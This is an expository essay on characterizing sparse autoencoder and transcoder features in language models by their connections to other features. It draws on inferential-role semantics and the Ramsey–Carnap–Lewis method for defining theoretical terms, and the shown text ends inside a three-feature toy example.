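# Characterizing a network feature by its relations to other features

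## Features, dictionaries and the usual ways of describing a feature

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes in terms a person can follow. Much of this work studies *features*. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activity that has some strength on each input and that researchers treat as one component of what the network represents. Some features have obvious names. For example, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* lists features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Many others have no everyday name, particularly in the middle layers of a large model. Researchers can still describe such a feature by which other features excite it, which it excites, which fire along with it, and which broader or narrower features it belongs with.

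### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a *logit*. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, an *embedding* matrix turns each input token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that alternate between two kinds. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. They expand the vector into a larger set of neurons, apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, and compress the result back to the original size. After the last layer, an *unembedding* matrix turns the final vector into logits.

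Both kinds of layer add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream* and treat it as a communication channel. Apart from a normalization step, layers read from it and write to it by linear operations, so one can compute the direct connection between two components by multiplying their weight matrices, even when many layers separate them.

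Neurons are poor units to describe because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is *superposition*. A model has more things to represent than it has neurons, but few of those things are present in any one input, so training can represent them as overlapping combinations of neurons. Training can also favor mixed neurons without superposition, as a toy case in the same paper shows. In it, one on-off neuron has to serve four equally common, mutually exclusive situations. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to one situation, and about 0.7 if it responds to two and the model hedges between them.

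### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

To recover the underlying combinations, researchers train a second, smaller network on activations that they have recorded from the model. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large stock. In the design of Bricken and colleagues, it first computes a strength for each feature $i$,

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) + c_i\big),$$

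and then rebuilds the vector from the features whose strength came out above zero:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the feature's *encoder vector*, the direction it reads from, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its *decoder vector*, the direction it writes to. The dot product measures how far the activation points along the encoder vector. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the learned offset $c_i$ sets a threshold that the dot product must exceed for the feature to fire. Later designs cut off weak activity in other ways, such as keeping only the largest few strengths. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty prevents the SAE from simply copying its input and leaves only a few features active at a time.

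The full set of features that one training run produces for a model is a *dictionary*. The researcher chooses its size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons.

Researchers commonly identify a feature with its decoder vector alone. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue for treating it as the encoder–decoder pair, because reading and writing are different operations and a feature can make sense in only one of them. The pair is clearly the better choice for describing a feature by its relations, since the feature's incoming relations depend on its encoder vector and its outgoing relations depend on its decoder vector.

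A *transcoder* uses the same two steps with a different target. An SAE has to reproduce the vector it received, whereas a transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and has to produce that layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted this substitute because of what it does for connections. Between an SAE feature below an MLP layer and another above it lie thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the effect of the lower feature on the upper one changes from input to input. With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, the direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same token is

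$$a_i \,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j),$$

a strength that depends on the prompt times a number that never changes. The substitution seems to cost little in readability. In a blind rating of 50 features of each type from the same layer, Dunefsky and colleagues saw an interpretable pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to the *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT). A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ therefore adds up contributions from features at all layers $\ell'$ up to and including $\ell$:

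$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{\ell'} .$$

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the chains of features one has to read. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders, one per layer, gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. The original model may pass the signal up step by step, though, in which case the shorter path is less faithful to it. These replacements also only approximate the original model. The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model matched that model's most likely next token on half of the test prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dictionary of 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, still left a normalized reconstruction error of about 22%. A connection between two features therefore describes the replacement, and showing that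 it also holds in the original model takes an experiment on that model.

### Steering and ablation

Such experiments change a feature's strength and record the effects. *Steering* means setting the strength by hand, higher or lower than it would have been, and *ablation* means setting it to zero. In an SAE, ablating feature $i$ amounts to subtracting $a_i\mathbf{d}_i$ from the activation and running the rest of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without, because comparing the ablated reconstruction with the original activation would mix the feature's effect with the SAE's own error.

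The best-known case of steering is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude. Grindrod (2026) recounts in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that researchers raised the feature's activation so high that Claude talked only about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge. Grindrod, a philosopher of language, adds that steering usually has a visible effect only at strengths the feature would not normally reach, and that it often breaks the model's output. Ablation stays closer to ordinary conditions, but it can miss a feature's contribution. Ameisen and colleagues often saw several mechanisms contribute to one result in parallel, so the output can stay the same even when a contributing feature is removed.

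### Top activating examples and promoted tokens

Two descriptors are standard. The first is a feature's *top activating examples*, the snippets of text on which it fires most strongly. Researchers collect these by running the model over a large corpus, recording the feature's strength at every token and keeping the strongest cases, often with a few weaker ones for comparison. A person or another language model then looks for what the snippets share and writes a label. The second descriptor is the output tokens that the feature most promotes, which researchers find by projecting its decoder vector onto the output vocabulary.

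The examples show when a feature fires but not what effect it has, and they depend on the corpus. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that in some SAEs for Google's Gemma-2 model, up to 29% of features look "dead", meaning that no text in the dataset activates them. But they activated 62% of a sample of dead features from the residual stream, and 9% of those from MLP layers, with prompts built from the tokens each feature affects. In most of the successful cases, the prompt was a start-of-text marker and one token.

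Even plentiful examples can mislead. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fires when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. From the examples alone, they first took it for a feature for sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed. They caught the mistake by charting the feature's activity over every pair of two-digit numbers, but most subjects have no comparable chart. Labels based on examples can also be too specific. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a test of five coffee-related features from one layer, each with its own description. The features' activations did not distinguish the five, even on words chosen to fit those descriptions.

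The list of promoted tokens, by contrast, shows a feature's direct effect on the output but not when the feature fires. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that promotes the word "war" but fires mainly on sentences about business and finance. Together, the promoted word and the sentences suggest trade wars and bidding wars. Because the list contains only vocabulary tokens, it is a poor description of features that track something else, such as a token's position in the text. It tends to be more informative in late layers, where there is less computation between the feature and the output. Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of features in two Gemma-2 models promote a coherent cluster of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to more than half in the last. The overall share depends on cut-offs they set at the median of one chosen layer, but the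 change with depth is harder to attribute to the cut-offs.

Some of the features that fail this test have a specific effect elsewhere in the network that neither standard descriptor would reveal. Liu and Deng picked out features whose decoder vectors, judging by the weights, should change the next layer's attention, meaning which tokens a position draws information from. Ablating these features disturbed attention more than ablating comparable features at the same position did, by median factors of 9 to over 2,000 across the test runs.

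### When both descriptors are not enough

Using both descriptors together helps, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues got their best descriptions that way. It does not always yield a label. They compared the two descriptions of 100 SAE features by hand, keeping to descriptions that had passed their own tests:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
| --- | --- |
| They match | 41% |
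| They cover different aspects that combine into one meaning | 23% |
| The output side is a more abstract version of the input side | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

A short label for a feature in the last group has to leave out half of what is known about it, and which half it leaves out matters in practice. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features whose promoted tokens match what they respond to are relatively ineffective for steering, even when they look relevant, while features whose promoted tokens match their effect on the generated text steer well.

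Other features are hard to label because what they do has no fixed content. Hoang and colleagues separate *value-like* features, which go with stable information such as the country a city is in, from *pointer-like* features, which support an operation on whatever is in the prompt. In one of their tasks, the model sees a string of random words, then part of the string again, and has to predict the word that came next the first time. A feature that helps with this copying promotes a different word on every prompt, so no fixed list of promoted tokens can describe it. When they ablated the same feature in many contexts, the effects of pointer-like features were mostly scattered. The effects of value-like features were more structured but still usually spread over several directions.

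Some features have no visible theme. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) examines one that fires on a fifth of all tokens and has no interpretable meaning at the level of tokens. It is just as common for one label to fit many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so "say *during*" would be too coarse a label for any of the features involved. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report two "green" features that look alike on both descriptors but act differently.

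### Describing a feature by its connections

The alternative is a *relational description*, which mentions only the feature's relations to other features, to tokens and to outputs. Researchers already do some of this informally. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, consult a feature's neighbors when they label the more abstract features of the middle layers. For their addition feature, the connections separate two candidate descriptions that the text snippets did not distinguish. In the model's circuit, the feature takes input from features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and it feeds features for sums ending in 5. A feature that represented the sum itself would sit one step further along and would also take input from other pairs, such as 7 and 8.

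However, "connected" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own procedure. *Weight* is the fixed strength of the direct path between two features. For a pair of transcoder features, it is the term $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j$ above. Computing it requires only the trained matrices, so the result doesn't depend on any particular text. But it also doesn't show whether the two features are ever active together. Millions of features share one residual stream, and two that never fire together can still have a large weight between them.

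*Influence on one prompt* is the weight between two features multiplied by how strongly the earlier one fired on that prompt, plus the influence that passes through attention. Calculating it requires running the model on that prompt, and the result holds only for that prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate this limit with an imagined feature for Polish surnames that drives a later feature on one input. That result doesn't show whether English surnames would drive the later feature just as well, or whether the Polish surname feature might fire on other inputs without driving it.

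Two features *co-activate* when they are active on the same input or token. Measuring this requires a corpus in which to count such cases. Co-activation is symmetric and does not show whether one feature affects the other, since two features that respond to the same phrase will fire together either way.

*Generality* is a one-way relation from a broad feature to a narrower one that belongs under it. The usual measure is the fraction of the narrow feature's activations in which the broad feature is also active. By that measure alone, the meaningless feature that is active on a fifth of all tokens counts as the parent of many others, so Cao and colleagues also require the decoder vectors of both features to point toward the narrower concept.

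## Meaning as a role in a web of connections

Philosophers of language have long debated whether a thing's connections are enough to give it meaning. According to *inferential-role semantics*, also called conceptual-role semantics, a word or thought gets its meaning from its role in a person's reasoning, perception and decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* reports that many see it as the main rival to theories based on truth or *reference*, the relation between a word and what it picks out. The theory is about people and their languages, but its arguments bear on how much a description of a feature's relations to other features can convey.

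The view that meaning is a role in a web of connections is appealing partly because some terms are hard to define one at a time. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, gives the example of Newtonian mechanics. No one can define "force", "mass" and "momentum" separately using only words from outside the group, and students learn them together by solving problems with them. A middle-layer feature is similarly hard to define on its own, because its neighboring features often have no everyday names either.

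### The meaning of "and"

The usual example is "and", a word that has an exact meaning but refers to nothing. Two rules govern its use. The first allows one to infer "*p* and *q*" from *p* and *q* separately. The second allows one to infer both *p* and *q* from "*p* and *q*". A word in an unfamiliar language that was used according to both rules would mean "and". Neither rule is enough alone. "Or" also satisfies the first, since "*p* or *q*" follows when *p* and *q* are both true. An invented word meaning "*p* and *q*, and it is raining" would satisfy the second.

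Inferential-role theorists disagree about what it takes for a rule to govern a word. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, the philosopher Robert Brandom explains it in terms of commitment. Anyone committed to *p* and to *q* is thereby committed to "*p* and *q*", even if they never draw the inference. This role is *normative* because it concerns what a person ought to infer. Gilbert Harman instead describes a *causal* role, which concerns what a person's thoughts tend to lead them to infer. In a 1987 paper that appears in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he suggests that a person who accepts two thoughts and considers what they obviously imply has a strong disposition to accept that too, unless they give up one of the two, though other factors can override the disposition.

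Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, spells out a causal role for "if … then". Suppose that a mind contains the sentence "if Felix is a cat, then Felix is an animal". The symbol in the middle expresses "if … then" if the sentence has effects such as these:

- Together with "Felix is a cat", it tends to produce "Felix is an animal".
- Together with "Felix is not an animal", it tends to prevent "Felix is a cat" and to produce "Felix is not a cat".
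- Together with the question "Is Felix an animal?", it tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat".

This list already resembles a description of a circuit, but not every cause and effect belongs in a conceptual role. Block compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes only the causes and effects that bear on human dining and so excludes any effect herring have on penguins. Likewise, a word's conceptual role includes the causal relations that carry inferences and decisions, but not the effect of newsprint on whatever people wrap in it.

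Mistakes are a harder problem for the causal version. People commit the gambler's fallacy and mistake coyotes for dogs. If a role includes every actual causal link, these errors become part of the meaning. Block illustrates this with a puzzle from Saul Kripke. One person says "57 + 65 = 5" by mistake. Another says it correctly, because by "+" they mean a function that matches addition except that it gives 5 for these two numbers. We can't tell from the answer alone which of them made an error. Defining the role by ideal reasoning would remove the mistakes, but it can also take the theory very far from how people think. Block cites Harman's calculation that a reasoner who updated degrees of belief in the ideal way would need about a billion conditional probabilities to handle thirty pieces of evidence. Block is unsure whether to use actual or ideal roles and leaves the choice open.

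Wilfrid Sellars, one of the founders of the approach, tried to connect the two kinds of role through training. In *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974), he held that to say what an utterance means is to classify it by its function, much as we do when we call a piece of wood a pawn. The function consists of three kinds of pattern. "Language entry transitions" lead from the world to words, as when someone sees a red thing and says "This is red". "Intra-linguistic moves" lead from words to other words by valid inference. "Language departure transitions" lead from words to action, as when "I will now raise my hand" leads to a raised hand. Children follow these patterns before they understand any rule, because parents who know the rules reinforce the right patterns and discourage the wrong ones. A child's speech can therefore be correct or incorrect even when the child isn't trying to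 follow a rule. Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves and transitions are.

### Short-armed and long-armed roles

Theorists also disagree about whether a word's role extends beyond the person using it. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, which people there call "water". A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth reason with the word in the same way, yet they refer to different liquids. A role that includes only what happens inside a person therefore can't determine what the word refers to.

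Block accepts this result and divides meaning into two factors. The first is a *short-armed* role, which runs only from the senses through reasoning to bodily movement. The second is a theory of reference, which relates the word to things in the world. Harman uses only one factor, a *long-armed* role that extends into the world. On his view, a concept is the concept *red* partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects, and a concept is the concept *danger* partly because of how it affects action. Block suspects that the difference is only verbal. To explain how someone can refer to Aristotle, a long-armed role would have to include the chain of speakers stretching back to him, which a theory of reference usually provides.

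The two-factor version has an answer to a well-known objection by Jerry Fodor. Fodor argued that if the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" were an instruction to look for a certain sentence in a library book, the question wouldn't be about Napoleon. Block replies that the theory of reference, not the short-armed role, is supposed to explain what a sentence is about.

In a language model that handles only text, the input and output tokens form the boundary with the outside world, as the skin does for a person. Features, weights and logits all lie inside that boundary, so describing a feature by its relations to them gives a short-armed role, one that stops at the boundary. A long-armed role, which extends to things in the world, has to pass through the people who wrote the training text or judged the model's answers. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to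 Language Models*, discuss an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that this indirect link is enough for reference, because most people also refer to most things through other speakers. They add that the link may be too weak to give a model's representations meaning of their own, since it sets no standard for when a representation is correct.

### Excitation in place of inference

Sellars's three kinds of pattern are a reasonable guide to what to record about a feature. Entry corresponds to the paths from input tokens to the feature, and departure to the paths from the feature to the logits. Describing the moves in between requires a substitute for inference, and some of the four meanings of "connected" are more suitable than others.

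Co-activation is a poor substitute for inference because it has no direction, whereas one may infer *p* from "*p* and *q*" but not the reverse. Generality has a direction, like the inference from "scarlet" to "red", but a broad feature can fire whenever a narrow one does without the narrow one affecting it. Excitation is a closer match because it is both directed and causal. One feature's influence on another on a single prompt is like an inference that someone actually draws. The fixed weight between them is more like a disposition, since it gives what the earlier feature would contribute if it fired, and Block counts such "would have" effects as part of a role. Negative weights matter too, because they are the nearest thing in a network to incompatibility. Sellars thought that avoiding certain combinations, such as "It is raining and it is not raining", played by far the larger part in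 meaningful speech.

A toy version of "and" shows how far the substitution works. Let features $P$ and $Q$ have strength 0 or 1, and let both feed a later feature $C$ with weight 1 and an offset of −1.5:

$$C = \mathrm{ReLU}(P + Q - 1.5).$$

$C$ has strength 0.5 when both $P$ and $Q$ are active and 0 otherwise, which corresponds to the first rule for "and". If the offset is changed to −0.5, $C$ fires when either feature is active, so it behaves like "or" even though the weights are the same. A description that lists only the weights into $C$ can't distinguish the two cases, so it must also include the offset or record which combinations make $C$ fire.

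The second rule has no direct counterpart. $C$ would have to excite $P$ and $Q$, but within one pass through the network, influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones. At most, $C$ can excite later features that play a similar role to $P$ and $Q$. It can affect earlier layers only through the output, when the model generates a token that becomes part of its next input.

Brandom gives a reason why characterizing a feature requires both its incoming and its outgoing connections. Someone with an infallible detector for "gleeb" things would know which things were gleeb but not what calling them gleeb meant. A feature's top activating examples are like readings from such a detector, because they leave out the consequences. Knowing only the consequences is not enough either. A person might know that someone who is AWOL is liable to arrest, but they don't have the concept if they have no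 idea what makes a person AWOL.

Another of Brandom's examples helps show that one feature can excite another without providing a reason for it to fire. A parrot can learn to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, but it doesn't treat this as following from "That's scarlet" or as ruling out "That's green". A "red" feature could do better in one respect, by taking positive input from a "scarlet" feature and sending negative input to a "green" one. But the "scarlet" feature would only add a number to a sum, and the "red" feature would fire if that sum exceeded a threshold.

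For the same reason, a feature's firing is neither correct nor incorrect. Take Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Suppose it also fired on 36 + 58, and the model answered 95 instead of 94. The answer would be wrong, but the feature could be described either as one for 6 + 9 that misfired or as one for 6 + 9 and this one extra case that worked as usual. As in Kripke's puzzle, the activations alone don't favor either description.

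In Sellars's account, trainers reinforce some patterns and weaken others with the correct pattern in mind. Training a network also reinforces and weakens patterns, but the people who train a language model have in mind only its outputs. The training target is the next token or a good answer, and no one specifies when a given feature should fire. Training the dictionary doesn't specify this either. So a feature has no standard of its own, though it can contribute to meeting or missing the standard for the answer "95".

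### Do language models get meaning from conceptual role?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that language models probably do have some meaning of this kind. They are responding to a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, in which an octopus learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people on land but has never seen anything they talk about. It can use "coconut" fluently but can't pick out a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn meanings.

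Piantadosi and Hill reject the assumption that reference determines meaning. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one. Their main example is the postage stamp. Stamps could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or consist of pheromones if ants used them. People understand the term without having considered all these possibilities, so their understanding can't be a list of referents. They know roughly that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards changed what counted as payment, the concept of a stamp changed too. In this view, reference is one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts but not others.

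"Meaning without reference in large language models" concludes that what a model means can be determined only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture, training data or objective. It also explains why text might be enough to produce the right relations. Human conceptual roles generated the text, so a learner can infer them from it, just as one can infer a theory of gravity from the motion of the moon.

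The stamp example is good evidence that meaning involves more than reference. It is weaker evidence that relations among internal states are enough, because the role it describes includes paying for things and sending letters, which people do in the world. Piantadosi and Hill's evidence about internal relations also comes largely from similarity. For example, models trained only on text recover much of the geometry of color, and researchers have aligned word vectors from different languages well enough to translate between them without a dictionary. Millière and Buckner doubt that this amounts to conceptual role in the full sense, which traditionally involves complex patterns of inference in something like a mental theory. Similarity has no direction, so the angle between the vectors for "scarlet" and "red" is the same whichever word one starts from, but the inference runs only from "scarlet"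 to "red". Connections between features avoid this problem because they have a direction and a sign. Still, they are causal relations, and whether a causal relation amounts to an inference is a separate question.

Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, argues that even mechanical symbol manipulation involves minimal meaning, because a system has to identify a symbol and its position before it can apply a rule to it. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, propose Brandom's theory as the right account of meaning for language models. They argue that because the theory starts from norms for using language, one needn't first settle whether a model has intentions or a mind. They look for those norms in the model's interaction with people, including training on human ratings of its answers. They acknowledge a tension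 between the theory and how networks process language below the level of symbols. This tension is sharpest for individual features. People rate whole answers, so even if Brandom's theory is true of a model's sentences, it doesn't follow that the features behind them have meanings.

### What the role view allows one to say about an unnamed feature

The word "and" has an exact role even though it refers to no object. Similarly, an interpreter can fully describe what a feature does without naming it: "It fires when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and it promotes features for sums ending in 5." A shorter label would add nothing to this description. The role view also allows an interpreter to distinguish features that share a label. For example, the two look-alike "green" features have different roles, so an inferential-role theorist would not treat them as equivalent.

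Describing a feature by its relations to other features doesn't justify the claim that the feature is *about* something. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is connected to other features and to tokens, but none of these connections reach the bridge itself. To say that the feature represents the actual bridge, one needs Block's second factor or Harman's long-arm roles, both of which include relations to the outside world. A description by role also doesn't justify calling the feature's activity on some input an error, unless the interpreter has a standard from elsewhere, such as the rules of addition.

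The role view also leaves open which connections belong in the description. Block asks whether two people mean the same thing by "tiger" if only one of them infers "dangerous", and whether the answer changes if they disagree about "animal" instead. One objection to counting every inference is that any difference in belief then becomes a difference in meaning. But if only inferences that seem true by definition count, "cat" and "dog" have the same meaning, because the inferences that would separate them, such as the one from "cat" to "probably able to purr", rely on facts about cats rather than definitions. Similarly, a feature may have thousands of connections, and an interpreter who keeps only the few that look essential may write a description that fits neighboring features equally well.

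## Writing the description as a formula with blanks

A description of a feature can mention neighboring features that have no names yet. The philosophers Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis developed a way to handle all of a theory's unexplained terms at once. Their method is to write down everything the theory claims, replace each unexplained term with a blank, and claim that there are things that fill the blanks. The same method can turn a loose account of a network feature's connections into a statement that is either true or false of a given dictionary.

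### Ramsey's three places

In *Theories*, Frank Ramsey (1929) imagines a man who records at each moment whether he sees blue, red or nothing, whether he feels his eyes opening or closing, and whether he steps forward or backward. A theory explains this record by things the man doesn't record, namely which of three places he is in, what color each place is, and whether his eyes are open. According to its axioms, the first place is always blue and the second alternates between blue and red. A "dictionary" connects the theory to the record. For example, the man sees blue when his eyes are open and he is in a blue place.

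Ramsey found no simple way to define the hidden things by running the dictionary backward, from the record to the places. Adding up the man's steps gives his position relative to where he started, but the record doesn't include the starting place. The record determines the colors of the places even less. The theory has five hidden quantities (three colors, a position and the state of the eyes), while the record has only three. Ramsey thought all useful theories have a surplus of this kind. He could construct definitions by listing a separate formula for every possible set of facts, but he considered the result complicated and arbitrary.

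He therefore left the hidden quantities undefined. He took the theory to mean only that there are some functions for position, color and open eyes that satisfy the axioms and fit the record.

### The Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence

The same step works for any theory that one can write as a single long sentence,

$$T(t_1,\dots,t_n;\; o_1,\dots,o_m).$$

Here the $t$'s are the new terms, which nobody understood before the theory, and the $o$'s are terms that people already understood. Replacing each $t$ with a variable gives a formula with $n$ blanks, $T(x_1,\dots,x_n;\, o_1,\dots,o_m)$. A *realizer* is an ordered list of $n$ things, or $n$-tuple, that makes the formula true when put in the blanks. Adding "there are" at the front gives the *Ramsey sentence*:

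$$\exists x_1 \cdots \exists x_n\; T(x_1,\dots,x_n;\; o_1,\dots,o_m).$$

This sentence contains none of the new terms, but it is just as testable as the original theory. David Lewis (1970) points out in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* that the two imply exactly the same sentences in the old vocabulary.

Every claim about the hidden things that fill the blanks has to go inside the same "there are", including claims a researcher adds later. For example, "there is a feature that fires on Hebrew" and "there is a feature that promotes commas" can both be true without any feature doing both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) quotes Ramsey's comparison with a story that begins "Once upon a time", whose later sentences have no complete meaning on their own.

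Carnap added a second sentence, now called the *Carnap sentence*:

$$\exists x_1 \cdots \exists x_n\; T(x_1,\dots,x_n;\; o_1,\dots,o_m) \;\rightarrow\; T(t_1,\dots,t_n;\; o_1,\dots,o_m).$$

The Carnap sentence means that if the theory has any realizer, the new terms name the members of one. Together, the Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence are equivalent to the original theory. Carnap took the first to be the theory's factual part and the second to be the part that gives the terms their meaning. Psillos (2000), in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, tells how Carnap presented the Ramsey sentence as his own idea in 1955, then credited a colleague, and finally found that he had underlined the passage in his own copy of Ramsey's book.

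Carnap also found the method inconvenient. If a variable replaces "temperature" in a sentence about yesterday's temperature in Santa Barbara, the sentence means only that something had a certain value there. It conveys nothing about temperature unless the whole theory is attached. Likewise, "$x$ is active on this token" conveys very little without the rest of the formula that describes $x$.

### Lewis's definitions

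The Carnap sentence doesn't settle which realizer the terms name if there are several. Lewis wanted a definition of each term, and *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) explains his method with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X later gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and the story continues with many more such details. The listeners have never heard these names, and the detective doesn't explain them. But if the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, the listeners can conclude that X is Plum.

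In general, each new term names the matching member of the one $n$-tuple that realizes the theory. Writing $\mathbf{t}$, $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{o}$ for the whole lists, and $\iota$ for "the one and only", the definition is

$$\mathbf{t} = \iota\mathbf{x}\; T(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{o}).$$

Lewis stressed that the $o$'s are "old" terms, which need not be observational. The detective's old terms include the names of rooms, the word "because" and any mathematics he needs to calculate the path of a bullet. Similarly, interpreters can use "weight" and "layer" to describe a feature because they already know what these words mean, even though nobody can see a weight or a layer by reading a model's output. The label of a neighboring feature can also serve as an old term if it has been well tested. For example, an interpreter could describe Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for 6 + 9 by its input from the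 feature for numbers ending in 6. If that neighbor's label were wrong, though, the new description would contain the same error.

Old terms must also keep their meanings throughout. John Winnie proved that no theory can have just one realizer, but his proof allows a phrase such as "bigger than" to change its meaning when applied to unobserved things. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* rejects such changes, so the proof doesn't count against Lewis's definitions. In a network, "excites with weight 2" must mean the same thing between two unnamed features as it does between a token and a feature.

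Suppose the detective made one small mistake, and Y actually went to the attic at 11:37. Then the story is not strictly true of anyone. Lewis's solution is that the names refer to the nearest realizer, provided it is near enough and no other is equally near. We can build this into the theory by replacing $T$ with a slightly weaker version that near-realizers satisfy exactly.

If two different triples fit the story, Lewis at first held that "X" names nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. Choosing one triple would be arbitrary, and he saw no reason why scientists shouldn't hope for a single realizer. Carnap instead let the terms name some realizer without settling which, so that physicists could narrow the meaning later by adding postulates. Lewis later softened his view. In *Reduction of Mind*, he leans toward treating such a name as ambiguous, and in *Naming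 the Colours* (1997), he proposes that a term fails to refer if the realizers are very different and is indeterminate if they are very similar.

Carnap's rule suits a first draft of a feature's description, when the interpreter expects to add more connections. Lewis's original rule is better for a finished description because it requires that exactly one set of features fit. Finding a second set that fits therefore shows that the description is wrong.

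### A network with three unnamed features

The method is easiest to follow in a network small enough to check by hand. The network has two input tokens, A and B, one output token, C, and three features, which we can call $f$, $g$ and $h$ for now. Token A excites $f$ with weight 2, and token B excites $g$ with weight 2. Feature $h$ depends on both:

$$h = \max(0,\; f + g - 3).$$

When $h$ fires, it raises the logit of C. If only A is present, $f$ has strength 2 and $g$ has strength 0. Their sum is less than 3, so $h$ stays at zero. If both tokens are present, $h$ has strength 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. So $h$ fires only when A and B occur together.

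To write the Ramsey sentence, replace $f$, $g$ and $h$ with the variables $x$, $y$ and $z$:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists z\;\big[\, A \xrightarrow{\;2\;} x \;\wedge\; B \xrightarrow{\;2\;} y \;\wedge\; z = \max(0,\, x+y-3) \;\wedge\; z \xrightarrow{\;+\;} C \,\big].$$

An arrow with a number is a connection of that weight, and an arrow with a plus sign is one that raises a logit. The equation describes how the network computes the strength of $z$ from the strengths of $x$ and $y$. In words, there are three features such that A excites the first with weight 2, B excites the second with weight 2, and the third fires by the amount by which the sum of the first two exceeds 3 and raises the logit of C.

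The Ramsey sentence describes more than inputs and outputs. Another network might have only one feature, $k = \max(0,\, 2A + 2B - 3)$, where $A$ and $B$ are 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is absent. If $k$ raises C as strongly as $h$ does, the two networks behave identically on every input. But the Ramsey sentence is false of the one-feature network, which has no $x$ and $y$. Observational terms alone, such as which tokens go in and which logits come out, cannot express this difference.

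Now write $T(x,y,z)$ for the formula in the large brackets. Lewis's definition of $h$ is

$$h = \iota z\; \exists x\,\exists y\; \forall x'\,\forall y'\,\forall z'\,\big[\, T(x',y',z') \leftrightarrow (x'=x \wedge y'=y \wedge z'=z) \,\big].$$

This expression means that $h$ is the third member of the only triple that realizes the formula. Similarly, $f$ is the first member and $g$ is the second.

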